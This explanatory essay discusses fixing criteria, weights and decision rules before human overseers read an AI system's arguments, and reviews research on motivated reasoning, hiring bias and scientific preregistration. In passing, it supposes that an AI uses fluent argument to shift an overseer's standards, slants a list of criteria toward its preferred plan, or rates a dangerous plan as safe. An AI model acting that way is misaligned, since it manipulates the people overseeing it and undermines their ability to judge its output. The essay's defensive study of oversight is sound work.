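# Fixing evaluation criteria before human overseers see AI arguments

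## What it means to fix the criteria first

Fixing evaluation criteria first means writing down the standard for a judgment before seeing what is to be judged. Employers do this when they decide what a job requires before they open the applications. Scientists do it when they register an analysis before they collect the data, and public buyers do it when they publish their award criteria with the call for tenders. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) have their own reason to consider it, because an AI system can present a fluent argument with its recommendation, and that argument may change what readers think matters as well as their opinion of the recommendation.

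Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem that people struggle to evaluate what AI models produce as the models grow more capable and their output grows in volume and complexity. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on protecting users from persuasion by AI systems, describes the problem as especially pronounced under "capability asymmetries", where the AI outperforms the person evaluating it. The proposals it lists bring in more AI, for instance by having two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Fixing the criteria first is a more modest measure. It gives the judge no new knowledge, so someone who cannot tell a safe plan from a dangerous one will not learn to by writing down "safety" as a criterion. But it might stop her from caring less about safety because the dangerous plan was argued better.

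### What the overseer can settle beforehand

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it. Suppose an overseer runs the computer systems of a hospital that needs new software for its patient records. She asks an AI system for plans, and it returns two, each with supporting arguments. Plan A moves the hospital to the new software one ward at a time over a year, while Plan B moves every ward within a month. The argument for Plan B is much longer and more eloquent.

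Exposure is the moment when she first reads any of this. Before then, she can settle the criteria, which are the qualities on which she will judge the plans (here safety, cost and speed), and their weights, which are how much each counts in the final score. She can also describe scoring levels. For example, an 8 for safety might mean that the old system keeps running if the new one fails, and a 5 that a failure would shut doctors out of the records for some hours. A written set of criteria, usually with such descriptions attached, is called a rubric. She also needs a decision rule, which states how scores become a verdict. For example, the highest total might win, or it might win only if its safety score is at least 6. Finally, she can name who may change any of these choices once the reading has begun, and on what terms. She might allow changes only by a deputy who has not seen the plans,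 and only for a written reason.

Pre-commitment means recording the criteria, weights and decision rule before overseers see the AI's arguments, so that later changes are visible or barred. A written record alone lets anyone who checks it detect a change, but doesn't prevent one. If a second person computes the totals from the recorded weights, some changes become impossible, including sensible ones.

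### One choice worked through

The overseer gives safety a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and speed 0.2. She scores each criterion from 0 to 10, with higher always better, so that a high cost score means a cheap plan. The highest total wins. Suppose that a careful reader, unmoved by the AI's prose, would give plan A 8 for safety, 5 for cost and 4 for speed, and plan B 5, 7 and 8. Each total is the sum of weight times score:

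- Plan A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.3
- Plan B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.2

Plan A wins narrowly. Computing the verdict from separate scores with a fixed formula, as here, is called mechanical combination. The alternative is holistic judgment, a single overall verdict not computed from parts.

The AI's argument for B could change the overseer's decision in three ways. The AI may describe at length what a year of delay does to the staff, and the overseer may then move a tenth of the total weight from safety to speed. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, B wins by 6.5 to 5.9. This is a weight shift, a change, after exposure to the argument, in which criteria the overseer uses or how much they count. Alternatively, the weights may stay the same while a passage on backup procedures raises B's safety score from 5 to 6, in which case B wins by 6.7 to 6.3. This is a score shift, a change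 in how well an option seems to meet a criterion that itself stays the same. Finally, the weights and scores may both stay the same and A may have the higher total, but the overseer may approve B anyway because it seems to her the better plan overall. This is an override, in which she sets aside the result of the decision rule in favour of an overall impression.

| | Weights (safety, cost, speed) | Plan A | Plan B | Approved |
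|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fixed before reading | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | A |
| Weight shift | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.5 | B |
| Score shift (B's safety 5 to 6) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | B |
| Override | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | B |

Small changes are enough for B to win. Plan A is 3 points ahead on safety and 4 behind on speed, so every 0.01 of weight that moves from safety to speed cuts A's lead of 0.1 by 0.07. Moving 0.015 reverses the verdict, as does raising B's safety score by more than 0.2. Smaller changes can also reverse it in combination. If 0.01 of weight moves from safety to speed, A still wins, 6.26 to 6.23. If the weights stay the same and B's safety score rises to 5.1, A still wins, 6.30 to 6.25. If both happen, B wins by about 0.02, although the overseer could honestly report that she had hardly changed her mind about anything.

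The arithmetic is the same whether the reason for a change is good or bad. If the passage on backups describes real backups, the overseer should raise the score, since she is reading to learn such things. Pre-commitment therefore leaves scores mostly open, and scoring levels only limit how far she can move them. A weight shift looks more suspicious, because the importance of patients' safety does not usually depend on the details of a software plan. But it can also be justified. If she learns from the argument that the old software will stop receiving security updates in June, speed matters more than she thought. The danger is post-hoc rationalization, which means reaching a verdict first and then choosing the reasons or standards that support it. It can produce any of the three changes.

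### How a standard moves without the judge noticing

Warning judges not to change their standards may not be enough, because they can do so without realising it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda reviewed a large body of experiments on how wishes affect thinking, and distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. On her account, people who want a particular conclusion draw it only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". Bias enters as they construct it, because they search their memory for beliefs and rules that could support the conclusion and find only part of what they know. They do not realise that a different wish would have brought up a different part, so the result feels objective to them.

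Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people see themselves as above average more readily on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on unambiguous ones, since everyone can define an ambiguous trait by the attributes they have plenty of. The tendency shrank when people had to use specific definitions. "Safe" is about as open to interpretation as "sensitive", which is an argument for writing out the scoring levels. Tetlock found that telling participants they would have to justify their judgments to others reduced their biases only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards had no effect, even though they had not yet judged. Tetlock varied accountability rather than criteria, so this supports fixing criteria first only indirectly.

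Kunda also stressed that reality limits the process. Students led to believe that introversion helps academic success described themselves as less extraverted than other students did, but they still called themselves extraverted. By analogy, one would expect the hospital's overseer to give safety slightly less weight, not to conclude that it is unimportant. That small shift can be enough to change the outcome of a close contest.

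Experiments on emerging preferences suggest that an overseer's judgment can be biased even if she starts with no preference about which plan wins. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave people a prior preference for one alternative and found that they distorted new information in its favour. People with no initial preference did the same for whichever alternative began to lead. Both distortions were larger than the one that follows a decision, when people talk themselves into what they have chosen. *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports a similar result for two hypothetical brands that participants learned about one attribute at a time, even when they did not have to make a choice.

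In this method, described in DeKay's (2015) review *Predecisional Information Distortion*, participants evaluate each item of information as it arrives and state their current preference before they see the next. Distortion shows up when the current preference predicts the next evaluation. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* describes an experiment with 223 participants in which removing the intermediate questions did not significantly affect the final choices, which is some evidence that the questions do not create the preference they are meant to detect. A more important limitation here is that the method measures how favourably people view each item but not how much weight they give it, so in the hospital's terms, Russo and colleagues found a score shift.

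Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured both. They asked 80 undergraduates to imagine waiting for a job offer. The students rated the desirability of features such as a long or a short commute, and then the importance, from 0 to 8, of four dimensions: commute, office, vacation and salary. They handed in the booklet, worked on an unrelated task for five to ten minutes, and received two offers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute but a low salary and little vacation. Bonnie's Best offered a higher salary and more vacation but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. To sway the choice, the experimenters placed one firm in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial one, and swapped the locations for half of the students. The students then chose an offer and rated everything again.

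The location swayed students as intended. With the good location, 92 per cent chose Splendor; with the bad one, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. Students who chose Splendor also rated its other features as more desirable than they had at the start, and students who rejected it rated them as less desirable. Before the offers, the two groups did not differ reliably in how much importance they gave to the office and the commute, Splendor's strong points, but afterwards they did. They also diverged significantly on the importance of vacation, leaving salary as the only exception. Good restaurants near the workplace are a fair reason to take a job, but they don't justify caring more about having one's own office. The shifts were most robust when the researchers multiplied desirability by importance, the same kind of product that makes up the hospital's totals. The students' average confidence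 ratings were above 4 on a scale that ended at 5.

The students might only have been defending a choice they had already made, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 80 more. They left out the location, so that nothing favoured either firm, and told the students to hold off deciding because a large corporation might buy one of the firms and eliminate its new jobs. The students gave their ratings while they waited, before anyone asked which way they were leaning. Those who eventually chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted towards it, but those who chose Splendor had barely moved. The evidence on weights was also weaker than in the first experiment, since only the commute showed a reliable divergence and the office narrowly missed. Without an outside influence, some students may also have changed their minds about commuting first and then chosen accordingly. That explanation is much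 less plausible for the first experiment, in which the experimenters controlled the location. On changes of preference in other types of decisions, Simon and colleagues cite Phillips (2002), *The distortion of criteria after decision-making*, among others.

The evidence that people shift their weights towards a favourite is solid but modest, and it comes from students considering hypothetical jobs. Simon and colleagues note that the shifts were smaller than those they had seen in legal cases, and attribute this partly to the legal arguments being more abstract and ambiguous. An AI's case for a plan is probably more like a legal argument than a salary figure, so the job studies may understate the problem, though this is a guess.

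Writing the weights down may not be enough to fix them. These students all recorded their weights before exposure, but the weights shifted minutes later. Nobody had reminded the students of their earlier ratings or asked them to apply them. The booklets allowed the researchers to detect the shift but did not prevent it.

In the experiments DeKay reviews, changing only the order of the information so that people leaned one way or the other early on typically moved the share choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, although everyone eventually saw the same facts. Studies of physicians did not find this advantage for early information. Paying people for accuracy did not remove the distortion, and professional experience does not protect against it much either. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports substantial distortion in both groups, though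 significantly less among the auditors. Holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it somewhat for the salespeople and not at all for the auditors. These accountability results are in tension with the Tetlock experiments, and they suggest that telling an overseer she will have to answer for her verdict does not reliably prevent distortion.

One method did eliminate the distortion. In a study DeKay describes, Carlson and Pearo had participants consider detailed descriptions of the options' attributes and their levels before the choice task. This comes close to fixing scoring levels in advance. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, studied the same kind of pre-exposure as a way to limit the effect of context on stated preferences. Separately, psychologists have used hiring decisions to test whether committing to criteria and weights protects preferences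 as well.

Overseers often have to accept or reject a single output without an alternative to compare it with. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, extended the research to single options, reasoning that people form an initial assessment of these too.

DeKay allows that letting an early leaning affect how one interprets later information may be a good way to reach quick, adequate decisions when the early information is reliable, as when a filmgoer trusts a favourite critic. But an overseer who begins with the AI's own case cannot assume that it is reliable, since that is part of what she has to judge.

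### A fixed standard is not a fixed verdict

Pre-commitment differs from making up one's mind beforehand because it leaves the answer open. If an overseer writes "I will choose the gradual plan", nothing in the plans can change her answer. If she instead writes down weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she commits to a way of turning scores into an answer before she knows the scores. Plan B would have won by 6.45 to 6.3 if it had deserved 5.5 for safety. The AI can still win the argument for B by showing that B is safer than it looks, but if she sticks to her weights, it cannot win by making safety count for less.

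Criteria written in advance can still be a rationalization if the overseer already knows too much about the options. If she has heard that one plan is slow and careful and the other fast, and she has a favourite, she can pick weights that make it win. In the job-offer experiments, the students gave their first ratings before they had learned anything about the offers. Pre-commitment needs the same condition, which is hard to meet in practice because someone who commissions plans usually has some idea of what she will receive.

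Decision rules can also come close to determining the outcome. Suppose the hospital's rule requires a safety score of at least 6. Plan B, which scored 5, is then rejected whatever its other merits. That may be exactly right for a hospital, but it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on one score, and a score shift of one point would readmit B and make it the winner. A threshold therefore makes it more important to describe the score levels clearly, at least around the cut-off.

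### Criteria written in ignorance

The main worry about fixing criteria first is that criteria written before anyone has seen the options may be bad. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can say in advance what they want. In their first study, MBA students were asked to imagine that they were still choosing a business school and to list every objective relevant to the decision. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, matched the ticks with their own list and ranked the ten most important. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6 on the master list, 7.6 of which were missing from their own lists. Ten per cent had left out the objective they later ranked first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

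The participants had recently made this decision themselves, so ignorance of the subject does not explain the gaps. Across three studies, they left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. Bond and colleagues saw the same pattern among 12 executives at a technology company. One objection is that ticking a box takes little effort and that a master list may plant concerns people did not have before. The rankings are only a partial answer to this. They also show that the students produced most of their top objectives unaided, so a list written in advance is usually incomplete but seldom worthless.

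A criterion that an overseer forgets in effect has a weight of zero, and applying the formula faithfully keeps it there. If the hospital's overseer had not thought of staff training, it would not have counted in the scores, however carefully she calculated them. Reading the plans might have reminded her of it, but she would then have wanted to add a criterion just when she had most reason to distrust that wish.

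Part of the trouble is avoidable, though. The students did much better with a list in front of them, and a list can be written before the overseers see the plans. Colleagues who have moved hospitals to new software before could write one, or it could be drawn from the records of projects that went wrong. The AI system that wrote the plans is a poor choice for writing the list, since a list of considerations can favour one plan as easily as an argument can.

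## The police-chief hiring experiments and their replication

Psychologists tested pre-commitment most directly in hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs, and measured whether the evaluators adjusted their idea of the job to suit the applicant. In the last of the three experiments, half of the evaluators had to state their criteria before reading about any applicant. The work soon reached people who run hiring searches. Albiston (2012), in *Empirically-Based Search Practices*, presented it at a University of California roundtable alongside a well-known study of orchestras that hold blind auditions. The evidence that committing early helps is weaker than such uses suggest.

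### Same credentials, different standard

In the first experiment, 73 participants each read about one applicant for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise, with experience of tough neighbourhoods but little formal education, or formally educated, with administrative skills but little street experience. Some participants read that the applicant was a man, and others read the same description of a woman. Participants rated the applicant's qualities and how important each quality was for the job.

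Asking both questions let Uhlmann and Cohen tell a score shift from a weight shift. Evaluators rated the credentials alike for both sexes. If they had read stereotypes into the descriptions, they would have rated the man as tougher than a woman with the same record. Instead, they changed how much those credentials mattered, so that the job seemed to require whatever the male applicant had, but they did not do this for female applicants for police chief.

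As with the hospital's plans, changing the weights is enough to change the outcome. An applicant who scores 8 out of 10 for education and 3 for street experience totals 6.0 if education has a weight of 0.6 and street experience 0.4, and 5.0 if those weights are swapped. Evaluators who stress education for a man and street experience for a woman therefore score him one point higher than her on identical credentials.

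The evaluators could not have caught this bias by checking their own answers, since each saw only one applicant. A good education and knowledge of the streets are both reasonable requirements for a police chief, so the bias appears only when researchers compare groups of evaluators. An overseer who reads a single AI output and then writes down her criteria is in a similar position. Her criteria may look sensible to any reviewer, and there is no second group to compare them with.

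The second experiment, with 112 participants, used a stereotypically female job, professor of women's studies. The evaluators favoured female applicants and shifted the criteria towards them, so the direction of the shift depended on who seemed to suit the job.

Other researchers found similar behavior. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which gender or race influenced the choice. Participants justified their choices by inflating the value of the preferred candidate's qualifications over those of competitors, and they appeared unbiased to themselves and to others. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) adds that people form such justifications while evaluating the candidates, as well as afterwards. If so, asking overseers for their criteria after they have read the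 AI's argument but before they give a verdict is too late to prevent this.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that evaluators who shifted the criteria in favour of men considered themselves more objective. In *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"* (2007), they induced a sense of objectivity in some participants, who then relied more on their sexist beliefs when judging applicants.

### Stating the criteria before reading

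The third experiment returned to the police chief, with 117 participants and a single applicant profile, which described either a man or a woman. Half of the participants rated the importance of each trait for the job before they read about the applicant. The other half rated the traits only after reading. All of them also judged how suitable the applicant was for the job. The male participants' average hiring ratings were as follows:

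| When men rated the traits | Male applicant | Female applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading about the applicant | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Before reading about the applicant | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Men who had not committed to criteria in advance rated the male applicant about a point and a half above a woman with the same record. Men who had committed rated the woman slightly higher, though that difference was not statistically significant. With commitment, the man's rating was 0.99 lower and the woman's was 0.78 higher. This would be expected if uncommitted men had overvalued the credentials in a man and undervalued them in a woman, although the hiring ratings alone cannot prove that this happened. Only male evaluators showed the effect.

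After stating their criteria, the participants judged the applicant holistically. Nobody multiplied their importance ratings by the applicant's qualities, so a man could still say that education mattered most and then mark down an educated woman. Any effect of committing to criteria came from participants staying roughly consistent with what they had said.

That is surprising after the job-offer experiments, in which the students' recorded weights changed, but the two results are compatible. Simon and colleagues measured whether the weights moved, while Uhlmann and Cohen measured whether the hiring rating still depended on the applicant's sex. People's weights may shift a little without leading them to treat men and women differently. The students also worked on something else before they saw the offers, which may have weakened the influence of their earlier answers, though this is a guess.

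### How much the third experiment can prove

The statistics are weaker than the table suggests. The design has eight combinations (male or female evaluator, male or female applicant, criteria before or after reading), so the 117 participants average fewer than 15 per combination. Albiston's slides also show eight combinations in the first experiment, which leaves about nine people in each.

The gap between the applicants was significant without commitment and not significant with it, but this doesn't show that commitment removed the gap, because a small sample can easily miss a gap that is really there. A sound test has to compare the two gaps directly. Uhlmann and Cohen did report a test of this general kind, a three-way interaction (p = .04), which tests whether commitment changed the gap by a different amount for male evaluators than for female ones. A positive result still doesn't quite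 show that commitment reduced men's bias, since it also depends on what the women did.

Even taken at face value, p = .04 is weak evidence. The estimate lies about two standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a small fraction of the estimate to nearly twice it. If the true effect were exactly as large as the estimate, a second experiment of the same size would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

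Using one applicant profile also limits what the experiment can show. Stating criteria may help most when the applicant has an obvious strength and an obvious weakness, because the choice of weights can then decide the outcome. The effect could also arise because people who rate the importance of job requirements before seeing a female candidate for police chief guess that the researchers are interested in fairness and act accordingly. An overseer reading an AI's plan would not necessarily have that suspicion.

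### The replication

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, revisited the hiring research with a much more powerful study. They class the work as only semi-independent because Uhlmann was one of the researchers. They combined materials from the first experiment of 2005 and the third of 2007, and added a manipulation that either threatened or affirmed participants' sense of self. They did not replicate the 2005 experiment on commitment, and the results they summarise include no commitment condition. The replication therefore tests whether the bias exists, but not whether stating criteria first removes it.

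The bias in favour of men did not replicate. Male evaluators slightly favoured the female candidates, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no overall preference (0.018 standard deviations towards the man). In some analyses, women discriminated on the basis of stereotypes, as in the earlier studies, but this pattern did not appear in other analyses. Tierney and colleagues had also asked independent scientists to forecast the results. Of 194 forecasters, 184 expected men to discriminate against the female candidates, and the average forecast was that men would favour the male candidate by 0.357 standard deviations.

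The weight shift failed to replicate too. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on the qualities evaluators saw in the candidate or on the criteria they endorsed. The one exception was that participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to construct criteria that favoured women, whereas such participants in the original work had favoured men. Making men feel objective also led them to rate female candidates more favourably, again the reverse of the earlier finding.

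Tierney and colleagues see some support for two explanations of why men favoured women. One is that participants have learned what such studies are about and try not to look sexist, and those who had taken part in a similar study before did favour women more. The other is that the preference is ideological, and people who strongly rejected sexist beliefs also favoured women. Tierney and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because men showed the preference, and other surveys suggest that men worry more than women about seeming sexist but support feminism less. Men whose sense of self had been threatened favoured neither women nor men. Tierney and colleagues offer an account that combines these motives, which they call highly speculative.

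Attitudes may have changed in the fifteen years between the studies, or the small original samples may have produced a false or greatly exaggerated result. The replication cannot show which explanation is correct, and both may be partly right. In either case, the gap between 6.06 and 4.53 is not a usable estimate of how much commitment would help today. Commitment cannot remove a bias that people do not have, so an exact rerun of the third experiment might now show no effect even if the method works.

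The replication is less damaging to the general idea that people adjust their weights to suit a favourite. Evaluators showed so little overall preference for either sex that they had little to justify. Participants who described themselves as objective did shift their criteria, though in favour of the other sex. But this is a finding about a subgroup, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. The job-offer experiments are better evidence for weight shifts than the police-chief studies.

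### Committing to a standard of evidence

The same paper includes a study that did test commitment, on a different subject. It builds on *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with strong views on the death penalty descriptions of studies with different methods and conclusions. Participants judged each study's quality by whether its conclusion about the death penalty fit their views, not by its method, a tendency called assimilation.

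It is hard to tell whether people in such experiments are following their beliefs or their wishes, because the two usually agree. In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied future parents whose beliefs and wishes conflicted. These participants believed that care at home is better for children but intended to use day care, for instance because they wanted careers. They read about supposed scientific studies that compared the two kinds of care, one using random assignment, in which chance decides which care each child gets, and the other using statistical matching, in which researchers compare children from similar families. The participants favoured whichever method suggested that day care does no harm, following their wishes rather than their beliefs.

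Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, reran this design on a larger scale and added commitment by requiring some participants to say which of the two methods they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. Ebersole also recruited parents who had already chosen home care or day care, since they had more at stake than people imagining future children.

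Participants who had not committed rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs no longer predicted evaluations of the evidence, and Ebersole reports that they also changed their beliefs more in response to it. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and reproduced the effect on evaluations, which Ebersole had predicted in a registered plan. They registered their own plan for comparing theories only after Ebersole had collected the data.

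The reanalysis found that commitment reduced assimilation towards beliefs. It found no sign of assimilation towards desired outcomes, even among conflicted participants, so there was none for commitment to reduce. This explains two entries in Tierney and colleagues' summary that seem to conflict. Under the theory that wishes drive reasoning, they report that commitment did not moderate assimilation, that is, make it weaker or stronger, but this refers only to assimilation towards desired outcomes. They also count as unsupported the theory that people simply aim for accuracy, which predicts that committing before or after knowing the results should make no difference. This implies that the timing did matter. They say in one place that commitment "eliminated" assimilation towards beliefs and in another that it "attenuated" it. "Attenuated" is safer, since failing to detect an effect does not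 prove that none remains.

The wishful thinking found in the 2011 study did not replicate, and parents showed as much assimilation as people who only intended to have children. The child-care data support committing to criteria in advance as a remedy for judging evidence by what one already believes, but they do not show whether it also helps against wishful thinking. Writing down what counts as good evidence may therefore help an overseer who is inclined to accept an AI's argument because it confirms her opinion. It is unknown whether it would help if she wants to approve a plan because the project is late.

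Ebersole's other experiments concern predictions rather than standards. Participants predicted how well they would do on a difficult anagram task, some before doing it and others only after finishing. Those who predicted beforehand were further off, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. People who "predict" afterwards apparently shift the prediction towards what happened, so the result surprises them less and they learn less from it. Ebersole found that faulty memory of the earlier ability ratings did not seem to explain the difference. The hospital's overseer could use this by noting, next to her criteria, what she expects a good plan to contain.

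### Is it wrong to doubt a surprising result?

Tierney and colleagues point out that assimilation towards beliefs is arguably compatible with rational updating. If a study reports that the earth is flat, it is sensible to think worse of the study. Asking people to commit to an opinion of a method beforehand may therefore suppress a legitimate inference along with the bias.

Suppose a parent is 80 per cent sure that home care is better for children than day care. She reads a study comparing the two and thinks its method is equally likely to be sound or poor. A sound method gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and a poor one 50 per cent. Given her beliefs, a sound method would favour day care with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the study favours day care, she should lower her probability that the method is sound from 0.5 to 0.26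 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 0.34. If it favours home care, she should raise it to about 0.60. Two people with opposite beliefs would therefore rate the same method differently after seeing the same result, even if both reasoned correctly.

Commitment is still useful because it can help the parent avoid a tempting error when she decides how far to change her mind about child care. The correct calculation uses her original opinion of the method, 0.5, and lowers her confidence in home care from 0.80 to about 0.63. If she uses the lowered figure of 0.34 instead, her confidence falls only to about 0.70, because she has counted her prior belief twice, once to discredit the study and again when updating on it. Writing down her opinion of the method beforehand preserves the original figure. This could be one reason why Ebersole's committed participants changed their beliefs more, but the experiment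 cannot settle it. The studies were materials for the experiment, not real evidence with a known right answer, so a larger change in belief was not necessarily a more accurate one.

The gain from commitment also depends on what people commit to. The strengths and weaknesses of random assignment and statistical matching are mostly known before any particular study appears, so one surprising result should rarely change an evaluator's view of them much. Much the same is true when an overseer decides beforehand to trust test results over expert testimonials. But if she commits to trusting a particular AI system's risk estimates and the system then rates an obviously dangerous plan as safe, she should trust those estimates less, despite her earlier commitment.

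Political researchers also dispute whether people who judge evidence by its conclusion are biased or merely consistent. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, approaches this question through blinding, the scientific practice of withholding information that could sway a judgment. As its title indicates, blinding both exposed and reduced partisan bias. Commitment fixes the standard but leaves the swaying information in view, whereas blinding hides that information until the judgment is made. An orchestra can audition musicians behind a screen because the panel needs only the sound, but an overseer usually cannot hide the AI's argument from herself, because it is part of what she has to judge. She could, however, ask a colleague to remove the recommendation and give her only the evidence, which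 she would rate before finding out which plan it supports.

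## Preregistration in science

Scientists have tried committing in advance on a far larger scale than any hiring experiment has. A scientist who preregisters a study files a plan of what she will test and how in a dated public archive before she sees the data. This makes it harder for her to choose an analysis based on its result, and easier for others to notice if she does. Researchers have compared the results of preregistered studies with those of ordinary ones, and checked hundreds of plans against the papers that followed. Preregistration alone seems to have changed published results very little. Detailed plans, and plans that a journal reviews in advance, look more promising, though the evidence for them has serious gaps.

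### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

Anyone who analyses an experiment must decide how many participants to recruit, which ones to exclude, which outcome to report and which other variables to adjust for. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual name for these decisions, "researcher degrees of freedom". Most of them have several defensible answers. Picking whichever answer makes the result statistically significant is called p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Rewriting the hypothesis to fit the result is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

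By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. So if a drug does nothing, a single planned analysis will still find an "effect" 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher tries k independent analyses, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Independent analyses tried | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
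| 20 | 64% |

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the false-positive rate rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. Suppose a researcher gives a useless drug to equal numbers of men and women, and is willing to report an effect in men, in women or in everyone together. Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14 per cent, but the test on everyone reuses the data from the other two, so the rate is about 11.5 per cent. That is still more than double the 5 per cent her readers will assume, and none of the three findings would look odd in print, since a drug may well work in only one sex.

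This can happen even if she runs only one of the three tests. If she sees in the data that the women improved, she might test only them, but she would have run a different test if the men had improved. Claesen and colleagues also point out that inspecting the data can steer the analysis even when nobody is running many tests in search of a result. She can be sincere about this, like the people in Kunda's review who found only the reasons that suited them. Her choice of analysis, as with the weights in the hospital's decision, can change the verdict without changing any facts.

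Psychologists began to take the problem seriously after a leading journal published experiments that seemed to show people seeing into the future. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recount that critics blamed the results on questionable research practices, and that one group reasoned that since many mainstream studies used similar methods, much of mainstream psychology might be just as unreliable.

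### What researchers fix, and who checks it

"Preregistration" covers documents that differ greatly in how much they fix in advance. Psychologists normally mean a plan that includes the analysis. Economists often mean much less, as *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) explains. They register their randomised trials with the American Economic Association. The compulsory fields require little detail, and researchers can describe the main outcome as loosely as "health outcomes". They may also attach a pre-analysis plan, which details the hypotheses they will test and how, but only about half do so, and nobody vets the plans.

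With a Registered Report, researchers send their plan to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This reduces publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily than negative ones. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites a finding that 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the format to the parapsychologist Martin Johnson, who introduced a prototype at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s.

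| | What it fixes | Who checks it before the data come in |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry in economics | Basic facts such as the main outcomes, sometimes loosely | Nobody |
| Pre-analysis plan, or preregistration in psychology | Hypotheses, measures and statistical models, in as much detail as the researchers choose | Usually nobody |
| Registered Report | A similar plan, after criticism from reviewers | The journal's reviewers |

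### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 per cent) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication.

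Investigators who register a trial there have to declare its primary outcome, so they can no longer measure many things and promote whichever turns out best. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had significant benefits on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose, nearly half of these trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57 per cent. This shows that there was room for selection in the later trials, but not that the earlier investigators selected their outcomes.

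The comparison's weakness is that registration began for every trial at the same time, around 2000, when other things were also changing. Kaplan and Irvin reject one rival explanation, that later trials had to beat an existing drug instead of a placebo, because the share using placebos barely changed (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after). They take other explanations more seriously. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. They do not claim that registration caused the drop.

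Their definition of a registered trial raises a further doubt, because it requires only that registration came before publication. By their list, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when the law that created the registry passed, so the investigators cannot have registered those trials at the outset. They may have fixed the primary outcome in a private protocol, as many trials did, but in that case the registry did not bind them. Brodeur and colleagues also mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015), which compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration and found no sign of a change near the significance cut-offs.

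### Positive results in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44 per cent of Registered Reports in psychology had a positive result for their first hypothesis, against 96 per cent of ordinary papers. The 96 per cent is hard to believe as an honest success rate. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would have succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, and psychologists often run studies with a smaller chance than that.

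The comparison cannot show which feature of a Registered Report matters. Researchers who use the format commit to a plan, receive criticism of it, and know that the journal will publish a null result. Any of these could lower the share of positive results, and guaranteed publication would do so even if nobody had ever p-hacked. The two groups of papers may also differ in subject. Scheel and colleagues drew 152 ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", without matching them to the Registered Reports. Researchers may also prefer Registered Reports for claims they already doubt.

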